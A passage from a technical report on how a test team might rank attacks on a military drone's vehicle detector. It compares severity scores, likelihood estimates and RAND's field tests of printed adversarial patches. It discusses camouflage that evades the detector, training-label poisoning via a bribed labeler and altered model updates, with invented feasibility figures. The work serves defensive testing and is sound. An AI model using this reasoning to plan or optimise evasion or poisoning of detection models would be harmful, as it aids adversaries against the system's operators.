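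Shared steps can also make the cost rule give the wrong answer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that bribing the labeler costs $30,000, bribing the reviewer costs $40,000 and breaking into the platform costs $50,000. Working upward, the analyst adds the cheaper option in each half and gets $70,000. But breaking into the platform once covers both halves, so the cheapest attack costs $50,000. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give a tree of the same shape in which the upward calculation returns 4 and the cheapest attack costs 2. The skill rule still works, because counting the hardest step twice doesn't make it harder.

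They also prove that finding the smallest attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large tree. The drone team can list its minimal attacks by hand and needs only a rough order of cost to compare them. If an ordinary tarpaulin over the launcher works, it is almost certainly the cheapest complete path, so the camouflage flights should test it first. The outside analyst's label check should begin with trying to change a colleague's label, since success would make both bribes unnecessary.

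## Severity scores proposed for attacks on machine learning

Nagaraja and Bahsi filled their attack trees with existing scores for published software flaws. Several research groups have proposed severity scores for attacks on machine learning itself. A severity score comes from a fixed formula, so the drone team could score its four attacks in a day and test them in order from highest score to lowest. Whether this is a good way to order the tests depends on the formula's inputs and on whether the attacks with high scores are the ones that work.

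### How CVSS builds a number

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual way to rate software flaws. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on systems built around language models, used version 3.1 because it was still more widely adopted than version 4.0. An analyst grades a flaw on eight metrics. Four make up the exploitability score that Nagaraja and Bahsi borrowed, three measure the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the last records whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component.

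Each grade has a fixed value. If the damage does not spread, the formulas are

$$E = 8.22 \times V \times X \times P \times U$$

$$I = 6.42 \times \left[1 - (1-c)(1-i)(1-a)\right]$$

Exploitability $E$ depends on the attacker's position $V$, the attack's complexity $X$, and the privileges $P$ and user cooperation $U$ it requires. Impact $I$ depends on the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each scored 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The score is the sum of $E$ and $I$, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

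Suppose the team treats the drone's weakness to camouflage as a software flaw. The attacker's position is "physical" (0.20), the complexity is low (0.77), the attack needs no privileges (0.85) and no help from a user (0.85), and the loss of integrity is high. Exploitability is then 0.91, impact is 3.60, and the overall score is 4.6, which counts as medium. The altered update works over a network (0.85) but is complex (0.44) and requires high privileges (0.27), and it scores 4.4. The two scores are almost equal, although camouflage was six times as likely to succeed as the update in the invented attack tree.

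None of the eight grades records how often an attack works. A net that hides a launcher on one pass in fifty scores 4.6, and so does a net that hides it on nine passes in ten. Complexity has only two grades, and raising it to "high" for the weaker net would lower the score only to 4.2. Two grades may be enough for many software flaws, but a detector can fail anywhere from rarely to almost always.

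The impact grades have a similar problem. A detector that misses motorcycles and one that misses missile launchers would both be graded as a high loss of integrity. CVSS has optional environmental grades that let an organization adjust the score for the importance of what it is protecting. The team could use them to rate the drone above an office printer, but they apply to the whole asset, and the harm from a missed vehicle depends on which vehicle it was and who was driving down the road.

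### Weights from eight experts

Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, also graded attacks on several attributes, but chose ones that suit machine learning. The attributes fall into four groups: the access or knowledge the attacker needs, the attack's impact, its complexity, and how well it performs. There are eleven types of access, from control of the whole pipeline to the ability to change what a sensor detects.

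To weight the attributes, they used the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare two items at a time. For example, experts judged whether an attacker would find it harder to obtain data similar to the training set or to manipulate the sensor's data, and rated the difference on a nine-level scale. Comparing attributes only within the same group reduces the number of comparisons. Twelve attributes in a single list would need 66, while three groups of four need 21, including three to compare the groups. An attack's severity is then a weighted average over the attributes that describe it.

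The eight experts considered access to the deployed model file hardest to obtain, and thought access to similar data or to the sensor was easy to get. They also gave more weight to what the attacker needs than to an attack's impact or success rate. Evasion and model extraction by attackers who can see only a model's outputs therefore scored highest. Poisoning scored low despite its impact, because it requires write access to the training set.

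Camouflage would probably rank high under this method, since any enemy can change what the drone's camera sees. The low rank of poisoning is less appropriate for the drone, because the subcontractor's labelers already have write access. Weighting access above impact can also lower the rank of rare attacks that would end the mission, as ranking by expected loss does.

### Following an attacker through the network

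A severity score covers one attack at a time. Bitton and colleagues also extended MulVAL, an open-source program that builds attack graphs, so analysts can trace how an intruder might move from an ordinary computer to a model.

MulVAL applies rules to facts about a network. The facts include which programs run on which computers, which programs have known flaws and who can reach them over the network. MulVAL can import many of these facts from vulnerability databases and network scans. Under one rule, an attacker who can reach a program with a certain kind of flaw can run code on that computer. MulVAL applies the rules repeatedly, so the result of one step can become a condition for the next. The conditions for a step are joined by AND and alternative routes by OR, as in an attack tree.

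The original program treats a training set like any other file. The extension adds facts about the pipeline, such as which data trains which model, where both are stored and which jobs turn raw data into training data. For the drone, a scan of the labeling platform's web server alone would show only a flaw in that server. With the extension, an analyst could trace how an intruder might get from that flaw to the stored labels and, through the next retraining, to the detector.

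The developer would need details of the platform's network to do this, and the platform's owner may refuse to provide them. A scan won't detect a bribed labeler, so the analyst would have to enter that possibility by hand. The graph is most useful for attacks that begin with an ordinary intrusion, and it adds little to the analysis of a net.

### FRAME: feasibility, published success rates and harm

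*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a scoring system for people who know their own system but not the attacks on machine learning. The system's owner picks one type of attacker and answers a questionnaire about the system, what that attacker can do, and how much harm each kind of failure would cause. A language model rewords the questions to suit the system. Software then scores every attack on a prepared list.

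For each attack, the software multiplies the scores of the conditions that the attacker has to meet, each between 0 and 1. It does this once for a digital attack and once for a physical one, rescales both products, and multiplies each by a success rate taken from published experiments. The last step combines the two routes and the harm:

$$\text{score} = 10 \times \left[1 - (1 - F_d S_d)(1 - F_p S_p)\right] \times H$$

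Here $F$ is the rescaled feasibility, $S$ is the success rate, $H$ is the harm, and $d$ and $p$ stand for digital and physical. The maximum score is 10.

Suppose the attacker is an army that can get images similar to the training set (0.8), knows roughly what type of detector the drone uses (0.5) and can put anything it likes in front of the camera (1.0). It has no digital route. The product for camouflage is 0.40, and after rescaling it is about 0.90. If published physical attacks work half the time and the owner rates the harm at 0.9, the score is

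$$10 \times 0.90 \times 0.50 \times 0.9 \approx 4$$

All these inputs are invented. The calculation corrects the harm formula in *FRAME*, which is probably missing a "1 −". As printed, the formula gives a smaller value for greater harm, although the paper's text describes the opposite. It would turn a harm rating of 0.9 into 0.1, and the score would be less than half a point.

The rescaling has a large effect on the scores of difficult attacks. The software adds a small constant to each product, takes the logarithm, and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack on the list gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1. Suppose those two attacks have products of 0 and 0.80, an attack through the labels has 0.01, and camouflage has 0.40. With a constant of 0.001, the label attack scores 0.36 and camouflage scores 0.90, so a fortyfold difference is reduced to a factor of 2.5. With a constant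 of one millionth, the scores are 0.68 and 0.95, a factor of 1.4. A team that uses this method should check whether its ranking changes when the constant does.

An attack's score also depends on which attacker the team assumes. Special rules set the score to zero if the attacker lacks the access the attack requires. Attacks that need the model's parameters therefore score zero if the enemy can only observe what the drone does, but they can score above zero once the enemy captures a drone and copies the model file. The team should complete the questionnaire at least twice, once for an enemy with a captured drone and once for an enemy without one.

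The success rates come from papers published since 2010 in leading journals and conferences. A language model extracted the details, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy of 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications, which is helpful for a vehicle detector. Physical attacks succeeded less often than digital ones in every field. When no record matches the system closely, the software relaxes the matching criteria step by step and gives closer matches more weight.

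Researchers seldom publish attacks that fail, so these rates are probably too high for an enemy's first attempt. They also come from tests on other people's models. If the team's own flights showed that the net works 20 percent of the time, the camouflage score would fall from 4 to 1.6. The published rate is a reasonable starting value until the team has its own measurement.

Shapira and colleagues also show how to update a score after adversarial retraining, in which developers train the model on examples of the attack. For a model that ranks product reviews, they multiply an evasion attack's original score, 5.984, by its success rate after retraining, 30%, to get 1.795. But the original score already includes a success rate, so this method counts the success rate twice. If retraining cut the camouflage net's success rate against the drone from 50% to 25%, its score should halve, from 4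 to 2. Multiplying 4 by the new rate of 0.25 gives 1, which could lead the team to drop a test it still needs.

They validated the method on six working systems: the review-ranking model, a malware filter for email, traffic control in a mobile network, an image-quality ranker, a satellite communication system and a model that judges whether products are relevant. People who worked on each system completed the questionnaire and later said whether they agreed with the five highest-ranked attacks. Three specialists also discussed each ranking and rated its accuracy together, giving an average of 9 out of 10.

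Those ratings are weak evidence that the rankings are right. The owners had already stated which failures would hurt them most, so when they approved the ranking, they were partly agreeing with their own answers. The specialists saw the output before they rated it, and a plausible list is easy to approve. A better test would have had them rank the attacks without seeing the scores. None of the four stages of the evaluation involved attacking the systems, so even a perfect rating would show only that the software's rankings match the specialists' expectations.

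### CORTEX: counting civilian incidents

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, start from recorded failures. They sorted more than 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or trouble, into 29 groups. A group's likelihood $L$, from 0 to 5, depends on how many incidents it has compared with the other groups. Its impact $I$ runs up to 5, for physical harm or a leak of personal data. The score combines these with five modifiers:

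$$U = 1 - e^{-kLI}$$

$$\text{score} = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R$$

The modifiers, each from 0 to 1, stand for the sensitivity of the use ($C$), the level of oversight ($G$), technical exposure ($T$), exposure to the outside world ($E$), and the risk that remains after safeguards ($R$). Setting $k$ to 0.12 reproduces the published scores.

Camouflage is grouped with adversarial inputs, which have a likelihood of 2. The impact is 5 because a missed launcher can kill people. The published default modifiers cover six types of system, none of them a weapon. If the drone team uses the values for a medical diagnostic assistant, $U$ is 0.70 and the score is 0.81.

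Most of the 0.81 score is unrelated to camouflage. With these modifiers, an attack with a likelihood of zero scores 0.56 and one with the maximum likelihood and impact scores 0.90, so 0.81 does not mean 81 percent of the worst case. It also does not mean that CORTEX rates camouflage twice as high as FRAME, which gives it 4 out of 10, because the two scales have different starting points.

Another problem with the formula is that $U$ rises more slowly as the product of likelihood and impact grows, although Muhammad and colleagues say it should rise disproportionately when both are high. Raising the product from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to $U$, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04. The worst combinations therefore receive similar scores, even though those are the ones a test team most needs to tell apart.

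If the team sets the modifiers once for the drone, and all the attacks on it lead to the same missed launcher, the ranking depends entirely on the incident counts. Manipulated labels have 20 incidents and a likelihood of 3, so they score 0.85. Adversarial inputs have 17 incidents and a likelihood of 2. Manipulated labels would move ahead of the net because of three more civilian incidents, although no incident in the database involved an attempt to hide a missile launcher.

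CORTEX includes a simulation that varies the inputs thousands of times to show how stable a score is. The example settings vary likelihood and impact by only 10 percent in either direction, although a likelihood estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks on their own. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and Spektion, a security vendor, still listed 0.8 as the current version in mid-2026.

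According to Spektion, the method starts with the CVSS 4.0 score of a published flaw. The analyst adds a score for the agent's own risks, which OWASP bases on ten factors that amplify harm, and then adjusts the result with a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor. The method could suit a future drone that plans its own missions with a language model. It does not suit a printed net well, because the net does not exploit a software flaw.

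A caveat in OWASP's guidance about ordinal and interval scales applies to most of these scores. On an ordinal scale, a grade of 4 is worse than a grade of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Adding or multiplying the grades treats them as measured quantities, which can reverse a ranking, as a later section on combining scores shows.

### When formulas and raters disagree

Moia and colleagues scored the same threats to language-model systems with CVSS and the OWASP Risk Rating, an older method for ordinary software. One team rated all the threats under the same assumptions, so most of the disagreement between the two sets of scores comes from the methods. These are four of the results.

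| Threat | CVSS | OWASP label | OWASP likelihood × impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A01 (availability) | 5.9, medium | Medium | 33.1 |
| A03 (availability) | 7.4, high | High | 32.1 |
| C07 (confidentiality) | 3.1, low | High | 24.4 |
| C12 (confidentiality) | 5.3, medium | Low | 14.4 |

The official OWASP result is only a label, which depends on whether the average likelihood and the average impact are low, medium or high. By label, A03 ranks above A01, as in CVSS, because its average impact of 6.75 falls in the high band, which starts at 6, while A01's is 5.75. The product in the last column seems to reverse that order, but OWASP does not use it. Moia and colleagues calculated it to see how the values were spread.

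CVSS and OWASP do rank C07 and C12 in opposite orders. CVSS puts C12 higher because C12 exposes more confidential information. OWASP also counts how hard it is to trace an attack back to the attacker, and on this factor C07 received the worst grade, 9, while C12 received a 1. If C07 had also received a 1, its label would have dropped from high to medium. Intelligence services value attacks that nobody can trace, so a military team might want to count this factor too, but whether it belongs in a severity score is a value judgment.

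The threats' OWASP ratings were usually higher than their CVSS ratings. Six threats were critical under OWASP and none were under CVSS, so a program that tests every critical threat would not test any of them if it used CVSS.

People also disagree when they use the same formula. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024) and found that they rated some of the most common types of software flaw inconsistently. When 59 participants later rated the same flaws again, 68 percent gave different severity ratings. Raters could draw on years of examples of these flaws, but they have much less information about attacks on military models.

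For machine learning, the closest evidence on whether scorers agree comes from the eight experts in Bitton and colleagues' work. Their agreement was 0.75 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. With eight raters, this corresponds to a strong average rank correlation of about 0.71 between any two of them. But the experts compared the importance of attributes in general, rather than each scoring the same attack on the same system. That would also require them to agree on facts, such as how much an enemy knows about the detector. The drone team could check its own agreement with little effort by having two people score all four attacks separately before discussing them.

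### A score that events can correct

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a published software flaw within the next 30 days. Its model learns from records of which flaws attackers have exploited and from features such as the type of flaw and whether working attack code is public. Anyone can check the estimates a month later. If they are well calibrated, attackers will have exploited about one in ten of the flaws given a 10 percent estimate, for example.

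The scores for machine learning lack this kind of validation. EPSS can be validated because sensors around the world record attempts to exploit thousands of catalogued flaws. A similar model for military machine learning would have no data to train on or to check its predictions against.

A test team can still check part of a score by recording each attack's predicted success rate before the tests and comparing it with the measured rate. One program tests too few attacks for a firm conclusion, since a random ranking of four attacks would be correct one time in 24. Teams from ten programs could pool their predictions to learn whether, for example, published success rates are generally twice those measured in flight.

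### A decision in place of a number

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a formula. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed it to help organizations decide which software flaws to repair first. In the version that CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, uses, the analyst judges whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, how much control the attack would give, and how much the mission and public well-being depend on the affected system. These judgments lead to one of four outcomes, from "track" to "act".

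One of those questions concerns observed exploitation, but an analyst can still reach a decision when there has been none, because the possible answers include "none" and "someone has published a demonstration". If two people reach different outcomes, they can find the question on which they disagree, which is much harder with scores such as 4.6 and 5.3. However, many attacks can share an outcome, and the result depends partly on the judgment of the people who choose the questions.

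A version for the drone could use three questions: would success hide a launcher from soldiers, has anyone shown a similar attack working on a comparable model, and could a short inspection settle most of the doubt? All four attacks could hide a launcher. Published work supports testing the net and the base model, and a quick look at the net or an accuracy test on the base model would settle little, so both get a full test. Auditing 600 images can reveal a good deal about the labels, and trying to get a false update signed can reveal a good deal about the update, so those two attacks start with these shorter checks. The full tests take 14 of the team's 20 weeks, which leaves six for the labels and the update.

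## Estimating likelihood when no attacks have been recorded

The drone team can sort its four attacks by harm, by published demonstrations and by what a quick inspection would settle, but neither these criteria nor public records show how likely an enemy is to try each one. Analysts use several substitutes for that probability, most of which measure how easy an attack would be rather than whether anyone will attempt it.

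### What the record holds

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) has the most recent count, listing 93 distinct threats to machine learning. Of these, 26 came from MITRE's ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database, and 55 from research papers, whose attacks may never have been used outside a laboratory.

Two of the same researchers, Tidjon and Khomh, reported 89 attack scenarios in an earlier paper, *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), with 15 from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database and 13 from papers (which add up to 88). The number from the AI Incident Database fell from 60 to 12 in three years, presumably because the researchers changed their rules for what to include. Muhammad and colleagues, who used the same database for CORTEX, counted 37 incidents of manipulated labels and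 adversarial inputs alone. To calculate a base rate, an analyst would have to choose among these counts and then estimate the number of systems exposed.

Both studies break down their totals by source, so the totals don't show how many entries concern military systems. Almost no public cases involve military systems, partly because governments keep attacks secret and partly because a successful attack can be mistaken for an ordinary miss. Even civilian organizations have trouble sharing what they know. Georgetown University's research center CSET (2023) reported on a workshop that covered barriers to sharing accurate information about AI vulnerabilities.

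Armed forces have also fielded few such systems for long, and mostly in peacetime, when an enemy has good reason to hold back. As a 2022 RAND study of attacks on military AI points out, developers can often update a model easily once they have detected a particular attack, so an enemy with a net pattern that works would do well to save it for a war.

### What zero incidents can prove

A clean record still sets a limit on how often attacks occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten drones have each been in service for three years and nobody has noticed an attack on any of them. That makes 30 system-years. If attempts arrive independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per system-year, and someone notices every attempt, the chance of seeing none in $T$ system-years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

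$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{30} = 0.10 \text{ a year}$$

If the rate were higher than 0.10 attempts per drone per year, 30 system-years without an attempt would happen less than one time in twenty. But a rate of 0.10 still means an average of one attempt a year against a fleet of ten, so the clean record rules out much less than it seems to.

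The bound also depends on how many attempts people notice. If they notice one in five, the 30 system-years count as six, and the bound rises to 3/6, or 0.50 a year. If they notice one in fifty, it rises to 5 a year. A program can measure this fraction by having the red team stage attacks without warning the operators, then counting how many the operators report.

The assumption that attacks on each drone are independent is also doubtful, because one enemy headquarters may decide whether to attack the whole fleet. If so, ten drones over three years provide closer to three years of evidence than 30. The upper bound on the rate of fleet-wide campaigns would then be about 1 a year, even with perfect detection.

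Neither 0.10 nor 0.50 applies in wartime. Both are upper bounds on how often an enemy attacked while it had reasons to wait, and more peacetime years would only tighten them. The team also should not use the bound as an estimate, because it would be the same for all four attacks and so couldn't help rank them.

### Grading intent, capability and targeting

SP 800-30, a risk assessment guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does cover how likely an adversary is to attempt an attack. The analyst grades the adversary's capability, intent and targeting from very low to very high. Targeting means how closely the adversary has focused on this organization or system. The analyst uses these grades to judge how likely the adversary is to start the attack, then separately judges how likely the attack is to cause harm once started. A lookup table combines the two judgments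 into an overall likelihood. The result is "low" for an attack that an adversary will almost never start but that almost always causes harm, and also for one that an adversary will almost certainly start but that almost never causes harm.

This breakdown separates the likelihood of an attempt from the probability that an attempt succeeds, as the formula for expected mission loss requires. Evidence for the grades is hard to find. Capability and intent mostly describe the enemy, so a well-funded army at war would get "very high" on both, whether the attack uses camouflage, the labels, the base model or the update. Only the targeting grade is likely to differ between these attacks, for instance if a foreign service has approached employees of the labeling subcontractor.

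That kind of fact has to come from intelligence. The Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) warns that intelligence staff are often limited in what they can provide, and that general briefings may have little bearing on the system or on an adversary's future capabilities. It advises programs to ask early and to specify the hardware, software, data flows and mission. The drone team should therefore ask about named suppliers and the drone's particular camera, rather than whether anyone threatens drones. If intelligence staff have seen nothing, the team still has a count of zero with an unknown detection rate.

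### The table top guide's likelihood score

The Department of War suggests a simpler method for its own exercises. Its example rubric combines the cost or effort of an attack and its chance of success into a score, typically from 1 to 5. The leader of the opposing force scores each attack and has to write down the reasoning, since words like "easy" or "moderate" aren't enough. Operators and engineers can then argue for a higher or lower score, for example because a defender would notice the attack. The group can also lower the score if the attacker would have trouble gaining access.

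The guide calls this score a likelihood but states that it does not assess the adversary's intent or "the probability of attack". An appendix divides likelihood into threat, which includes the attacker's motive, and vulnerability, and explains that participants typically leave out threat. If the program has dedicated intelligence support, the intelligence experts should adjust the score.

The appendix also causes confusion by wording the disclaimer differently. According to the appendix, likelihood is generally not an assessment of the probability that the system will be susceptible to the attack, although one of the rubric's two dimensions is the chance of success. A team that uses the rubric should write its own definition of likelihood at the top of the sheet.

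A single score also hides which dimension produced it. A cheap attack that seldom works and an expensive one that usually works can both get a middling score. An enemy with little money is more likely to try the cheap attack, while an intelligence service may hardly notice the difference in price. Testers also need to see the two estimates separately, because test flights can correct an estimate of success but not an estimate of what a bribe costs. The team should keep both grades next to the combined score.

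### Attack potential

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, grades effort in more detail. Evaluators give points for the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the target that an attack requires, and for how hard it is to get an opportunity. The total is called the attack potential, and a higher total means a harder attack. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, includes a version of this as one of its methods. It calls the result attack feasibility, which is a more accurate name than likelihood.

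The table applies the points in the vehicle standard to three of the drone's possible attacks. The judgments behind them are invented.

| Factor | Ordinary tarpaulin | Optimized printed pattern | Bribed labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Expertise | None: 0 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
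| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialized: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 0 | 17 | 27 |
| Feasibility | High | Medium | Very low |

Most of the labeler's total comes from the time needed to recruit someone. If the enemy already has a labeler on its payroll and needs only a month, the time points fall from 17 to 4, the total falls to 14, and feasibility rises from very low to medium. The team cannot tell which case applies.

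The points also describe the effort behind an attack that works, so the team has to find out whether an attack works before its rating means much. A tarpaulin is easy to hang, but its score of 0 is irrelevant if the detector can still find targets through it.

For cars, feasibility is a reasonable stand-in for frequency because there are many thieves with different skills, and more of them can carry out an attack that takes a day and ordinary tools than one that takes six months and a laboratory. The drone may face a single state with experts, a laboratory and years to prepare. In that case, the effort an attack requires has little bearing on its frequency, because the only attacker can carry out both easy and hard attacks.

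### Asking experts and checking their answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method for weighting experts by how well they judge their own uncertainty. The analyst first asks each expert a set of calibration questions, often about ten, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value half the time and above the high value 5% of the time. The expert then answers the real questions in the same form.

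The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would match those percentages at least as badly by chance. Suppose one expert answers ten questions, and the truth falls below the expert's range once, in its lower part four times, in its upper part five times and never above it. That expert scores about 0.68. A second expert gives narrower ranges, and the truth falls below the range three times, in its lower part twice, in its upper part twice and above it three times. That expert scores about 0.002. Cooke weights each expert by multiplying the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. Even if the second expert's score for narrowness were three times the first's, the second expert would get less than 1% of the total weight.

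The drone team could take calibration questions about conditional success from earlier flight trials of other detectors, for example by asking on how many of 50 passes a given net defeated the detector. It would struggle to find questions about attempts. Whether a certain foreign service tried to recruit someone at a certain firm is rarely known, and the known cases are mostly attempts that someone caught. An expert who predicts flight trials well may be no better than anyone else at predicting a foreign general's decisions.

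Training can help people give ranges that better reflect their uncertainty. Bryant cites research in which, after training, about 85% of people gave 90% ranges that contained the true value about 90% of the time. Such training relies on questions with known answers, so it is less certain to help people estimate an enemy's intentions.

Ranges can still determine part of a ranking when single values can't. The invented conditional success probabilities in the attack tree are 0.06 for camouflage, 0.07 for labels when one intruder on the platform can defeat both checks, 0.02 for the base model and 0.01 for the update. Suppose experts estimate that the chance of an enemy attempting camouflage during a year of war is between 0.50 and 0.95, and that the chance for each of the other three attacks is between 0.01 and 0.30.

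| Attack | Chance of an attempt | Chance of an attempt that succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage | 0.50 to 0.95 | 0.030 to 0.057 |
| Wrong labels | 0.01 to 0.30 | 0.0007 to 0.021 |
| Base model | 0.01 to 0.30 | 0.0002 to 0.006 |
| Update | 0.01 to 0.30 | 0.0001 to 0.003 |

Camouflage ranks first wherever the true values lie within these ranges, so the team doesn't need to agree on an exact probability to put it there. The ranges for the other three attacks overlap, and nothing in the table justifies an order among them. Assigning each of the three a single value of 0.10 would rank them only by their success estimates. Camouflage's first place also depends on treating its success rate of 0.06 as exact. If flights lowered that estimate to 0.02, its range would fall to 0.010–0.019 and overlap with the range for labels.

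### Assuming that the enemy tries

Many teams avoid the problem by assuming that someone will attempt the attack and scoring only how likely it is to succeed. Official guidance supports making this assumption about cyber attacks in general. A memorandum issued with the Department of Defense's *DoD Program Manager's Guidebook for Integrating the Cybersecurity Risk Management Framework* (2015) required program managers to assume that their fielded systems "will be under cyber attack".

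Assuming that an attack will come removes the need to estimate the chance of an attempt, which nobody knows, and leaves a number that testers can measure. It also keeps a program from calling an attack improbable because the weakness would be expensive to fix. But assuming that some attack will come is different from assuming that every listed attack will. If the enemy has the resources for only one of the four, the chances of an attempt can't all be 1.

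Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a net and an altered update would each hide a launcher 20% of the time. The enemy has already ordered nets for 200 launchers. Using the altered update would expose a spy at the developer whom the enemy spent five years recruiting and who could do more damage by stealing designs. If the scoring assumes the enemy will attempt each attack, the two score the same, even though the enemy is preparing the first and would probably never try the second.

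This matters more when the chance of an attempt varies more than the chance of success. In the table above, the conditional success probabilities differ by a factor of seven at most, while the chance of an attempt could differ by a factor of 95. Assuming the attempt therefore leaves out the probability that could change the ranking most. The method is safer for comparing attacks that an enemy would find about equally attractive, such as two net patterns.

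Scorers sometimes also assume that the early steps of an attack have succeeded, as testers do when they use a white card. In an example of how to read its risk matrix, the Department of War describes an attack as likely to work if the adversary already has a presence on the network. Testers should list every such condition beside the score.

### RAND's test of whether attacks are worth the trouble

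*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) examined whether an enemy could use such attacks in practice. In its scenario, written for RAND, a US research organization, an enemy hides a valuable asset from American systems that search camera images, radar images and intercepted signals. The study covered only attempts to hide, not decoys.

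Zhang and colleagues first tested how much an attacker needs to know, using a small image classifier with 73% accuracy. An attacker with full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who had neither the training data nor the model's design, and so had to build a substitute, still cut it to 18%. This suggests that secrecy makes attacks more work but gives only modest protection, though Zhang and colleagues caution that they deliberately used a simple model and simple data.

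The researchers then tested the attack outdoors. They drove a Jeep around a site in the high desert while a drone filmed it with and without printed patches, from altitudes of up to 400 feet. They had designed the patches with complete knowledge of the three detection models that analyzed the video. When they inserted the patches digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. The printed patches stopped the models from locating the Jeep correctly at lower altitudes, but the effect disappeared above roughly 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the patterns.

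Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch might have to be the size of a football field to work at the much greater distances of real surveillance, which rules out moving vehicles. They added that even if a patch worked on 99% of video frames, the system would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. That interval matches a rate of 30 frames a second and assumes that the patch's failures are spread evenly over time. If the failures depend on the viewing angle, the detector could miss the vehicle for a whole pass and then detect it easily on the next one.

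The radar experiment was a simulation. Adding a one-foot metal reflector to each vehicle lowered a detector's accuracy score from 57% to 32%, but retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised the score to 56%. Reflectors also show up as bright spots, which could draw attention to the vehicle the enemy wants to hide.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Department of Defense than academic research implies, because the enemy often has cheaper and more effective ways to hide things. This argument helps estimate whether an enemy would attempt an attack, which feasibility ratings usually don't address. If an ordinary method works as well, a sensible enemy has little reason to print a pattern optimized to fool the model. However, the argument is based on incentives, not on observations of what enemies chose. Zhang and colleagues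 recommended making attacks more expensive for the adversary and setting up teams that can respond quickly when one succeeds.

The 100-foot limit is specific to that camera and those patches. A zoom lens or a sharper sensor would resolve the pattern from farther away, and a drone that descends to confirm a sighting could come within range. Two of the three models were also not designed for desert conditions, and none had a category for Jeeps. The drone team should therefore run its camouflage tests, including the one with the tarpaulin, at the altitudes and zoom settings that operators will use. If the printed pattern works no better than the tarpaulin, the enemy has little reason to print it.

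Later work has largely supported RAND's doubts about laboratory attacks. Shapira and colleagues, for example, found lower success rates for physical attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees that much academic work ignores operational conditions and may fail in the real world. It considers ordinary cyber attacks on a system's AI components often more practical, but only "assuming cyber access", and gaining that access may be the hardest step in attacking a military network.

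*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) gives managers a procedure for deciding when to pay for a model that resists attacks. It argues that a well-designed system around the model can also reduce the risk. In *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), the National Academies called attacks on the AI component high consequence and said the Air Force should add them to its cyber tests. That doesn't contradict RAND, since an unlikely attack can still do severe damage. The National Academies also considered strong cyber defense the first line of protection against many such attacks, and probably most, but it can't stop a physical measure such as a net.

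### Which substitutes measure likelihood

Only some of these methods estimate the chance of an attempt, and none does so well without evidence about a particular enemy.

| Substitute | Chance of an attempt | Conditional success probability |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-incident bound | An upper limit, for peacetime only | No |
| NIST's breakdown | Yes, if intelligence supports the grades | Yes, as a separate grade |
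| Table top rubric | No | Yes, mixed with cost |
| Attack potential | No | No, only the effort required |
| Cooke's method | Weakly, for lack of calibration questions | Yes |
| RAND's feasibility trials | Indirectly, through the enemy's cheaper options | Yes, for the models and conditions tested |

The table lists sources of estimates, so it leaves out ranges, which are a way to state an estimate. A range can be used with any row that produces a probability.

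The drone team should estimate the chance that an enemy will attempt an attack as a range, and record it with its evidence, separately from how easy the attack is. Where it has no evidence, it should leave the range wide instead of substituting a score for ease. If it used that rubric score as the chance of an attempt and then multiplied it by the success rate from its own flights, it would count the chance of success twice and leave out the enemy's intentions.

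## Scoring what a partly degraded model does to a mission

The drone team can work out what wrong labels would do to a mission, even though it can't find out how likely an enemy is to bribe a labeler. The usual consequence scales make this harder because they suit systems that stop working, while a detector under attack usually keeps working but makes more mistakes.

### A scale for outages and leaks

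The Department of War's table top guide includes an example scale for grading mission impact from 1 to 5 by delay, lost function and lost data.

| Impact | Delay to the mission | System performance | Data lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Non-mission capable | More than 2.5 hours | Severe impact or total loss of function | Classified |
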